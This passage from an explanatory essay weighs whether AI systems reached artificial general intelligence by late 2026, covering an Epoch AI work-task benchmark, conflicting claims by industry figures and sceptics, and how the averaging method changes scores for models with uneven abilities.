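However, the finding that no model passed any task is not conclusive. Epoch AI had already removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step. If a test drops each task once a machine can do it, only tasks that machines fail will remain. The sample is also small and comes from a single employer. In November, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as an outside contractor, though not as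 well as an employee.

The leading score rose from 65% to 82% in about a month. If the two rounds are comparable, that is fast progress, but the last few requirements may be the hardest. In his last paper on the subject, Dreyfus warned against the "first-step fallacy" of treating an early success as a sign that the rest will follow.

### Whether AGI has already arrived

In September 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that AGI was here, according to the newsletter Latent Space, which covered the release of GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said the same of that model. A month later Landgrebe and Smith wrote that "no machine will ever achieve artificial general intelligence". According to Mowshowitz, the business professor Ethan Mollick took a middle position in November, calling Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", after giving it tasks that included starting a profitable business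 and carrying out original academic research.

They don't disagree much about what the models have done. Brockman's company has long defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. By that definition he needs evidence about ordinary jobs, and the existing evidence doesn't support him. Latent Space found Astra fully capable of an AI engineer's work after using it extensively, but that is only one occupation, and Epoch AI's tasks were also ordinary paid work.

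Landgrebe and Smith use a much stricter standard. Their definition requires an intelligent machine to cope with processes that no mathematical model can capture. They can therefore dismiss any test a machine passes by saying that mathematics must have been able to capture it, and could still say that machines will never be intelligent even if one did every human job.

A "jagged" profile has very high peaks and some deep gaps, and its overall score depends on how the individual scores are combined. Hendrycks and colleagues average the scores from ten domains, so a model with full marks in nine and nothing in the tenth would score 90%. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, would give the same model zero. A reader commenting on the post by Hong and colleagues says that a method that penalises uneven profiles reduces GPT-5's score from 57% to about 24%.

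People can have uneven abilities too. Someone with amnesia who can't form new memories may still reason as well as anyone. Nobody would call that person unintelligent, but they couldn't do most jobs. Averaging scores across abilities reflects the person's intelligence, while penalizing gaps reflects the work they couldn't do, so neither method is simply a mistake.

AGI in the ordinary sense requires human ability across "most or all" cognitive tasks. If the standard is "all", the systems of late 2026 are not AGI, because they fail at office tasks that competent employees do every week. If "most" is enough, the answer depends on how one counts tasks, since a list of exam questions would favour the machines but a list of things people do at work might not.
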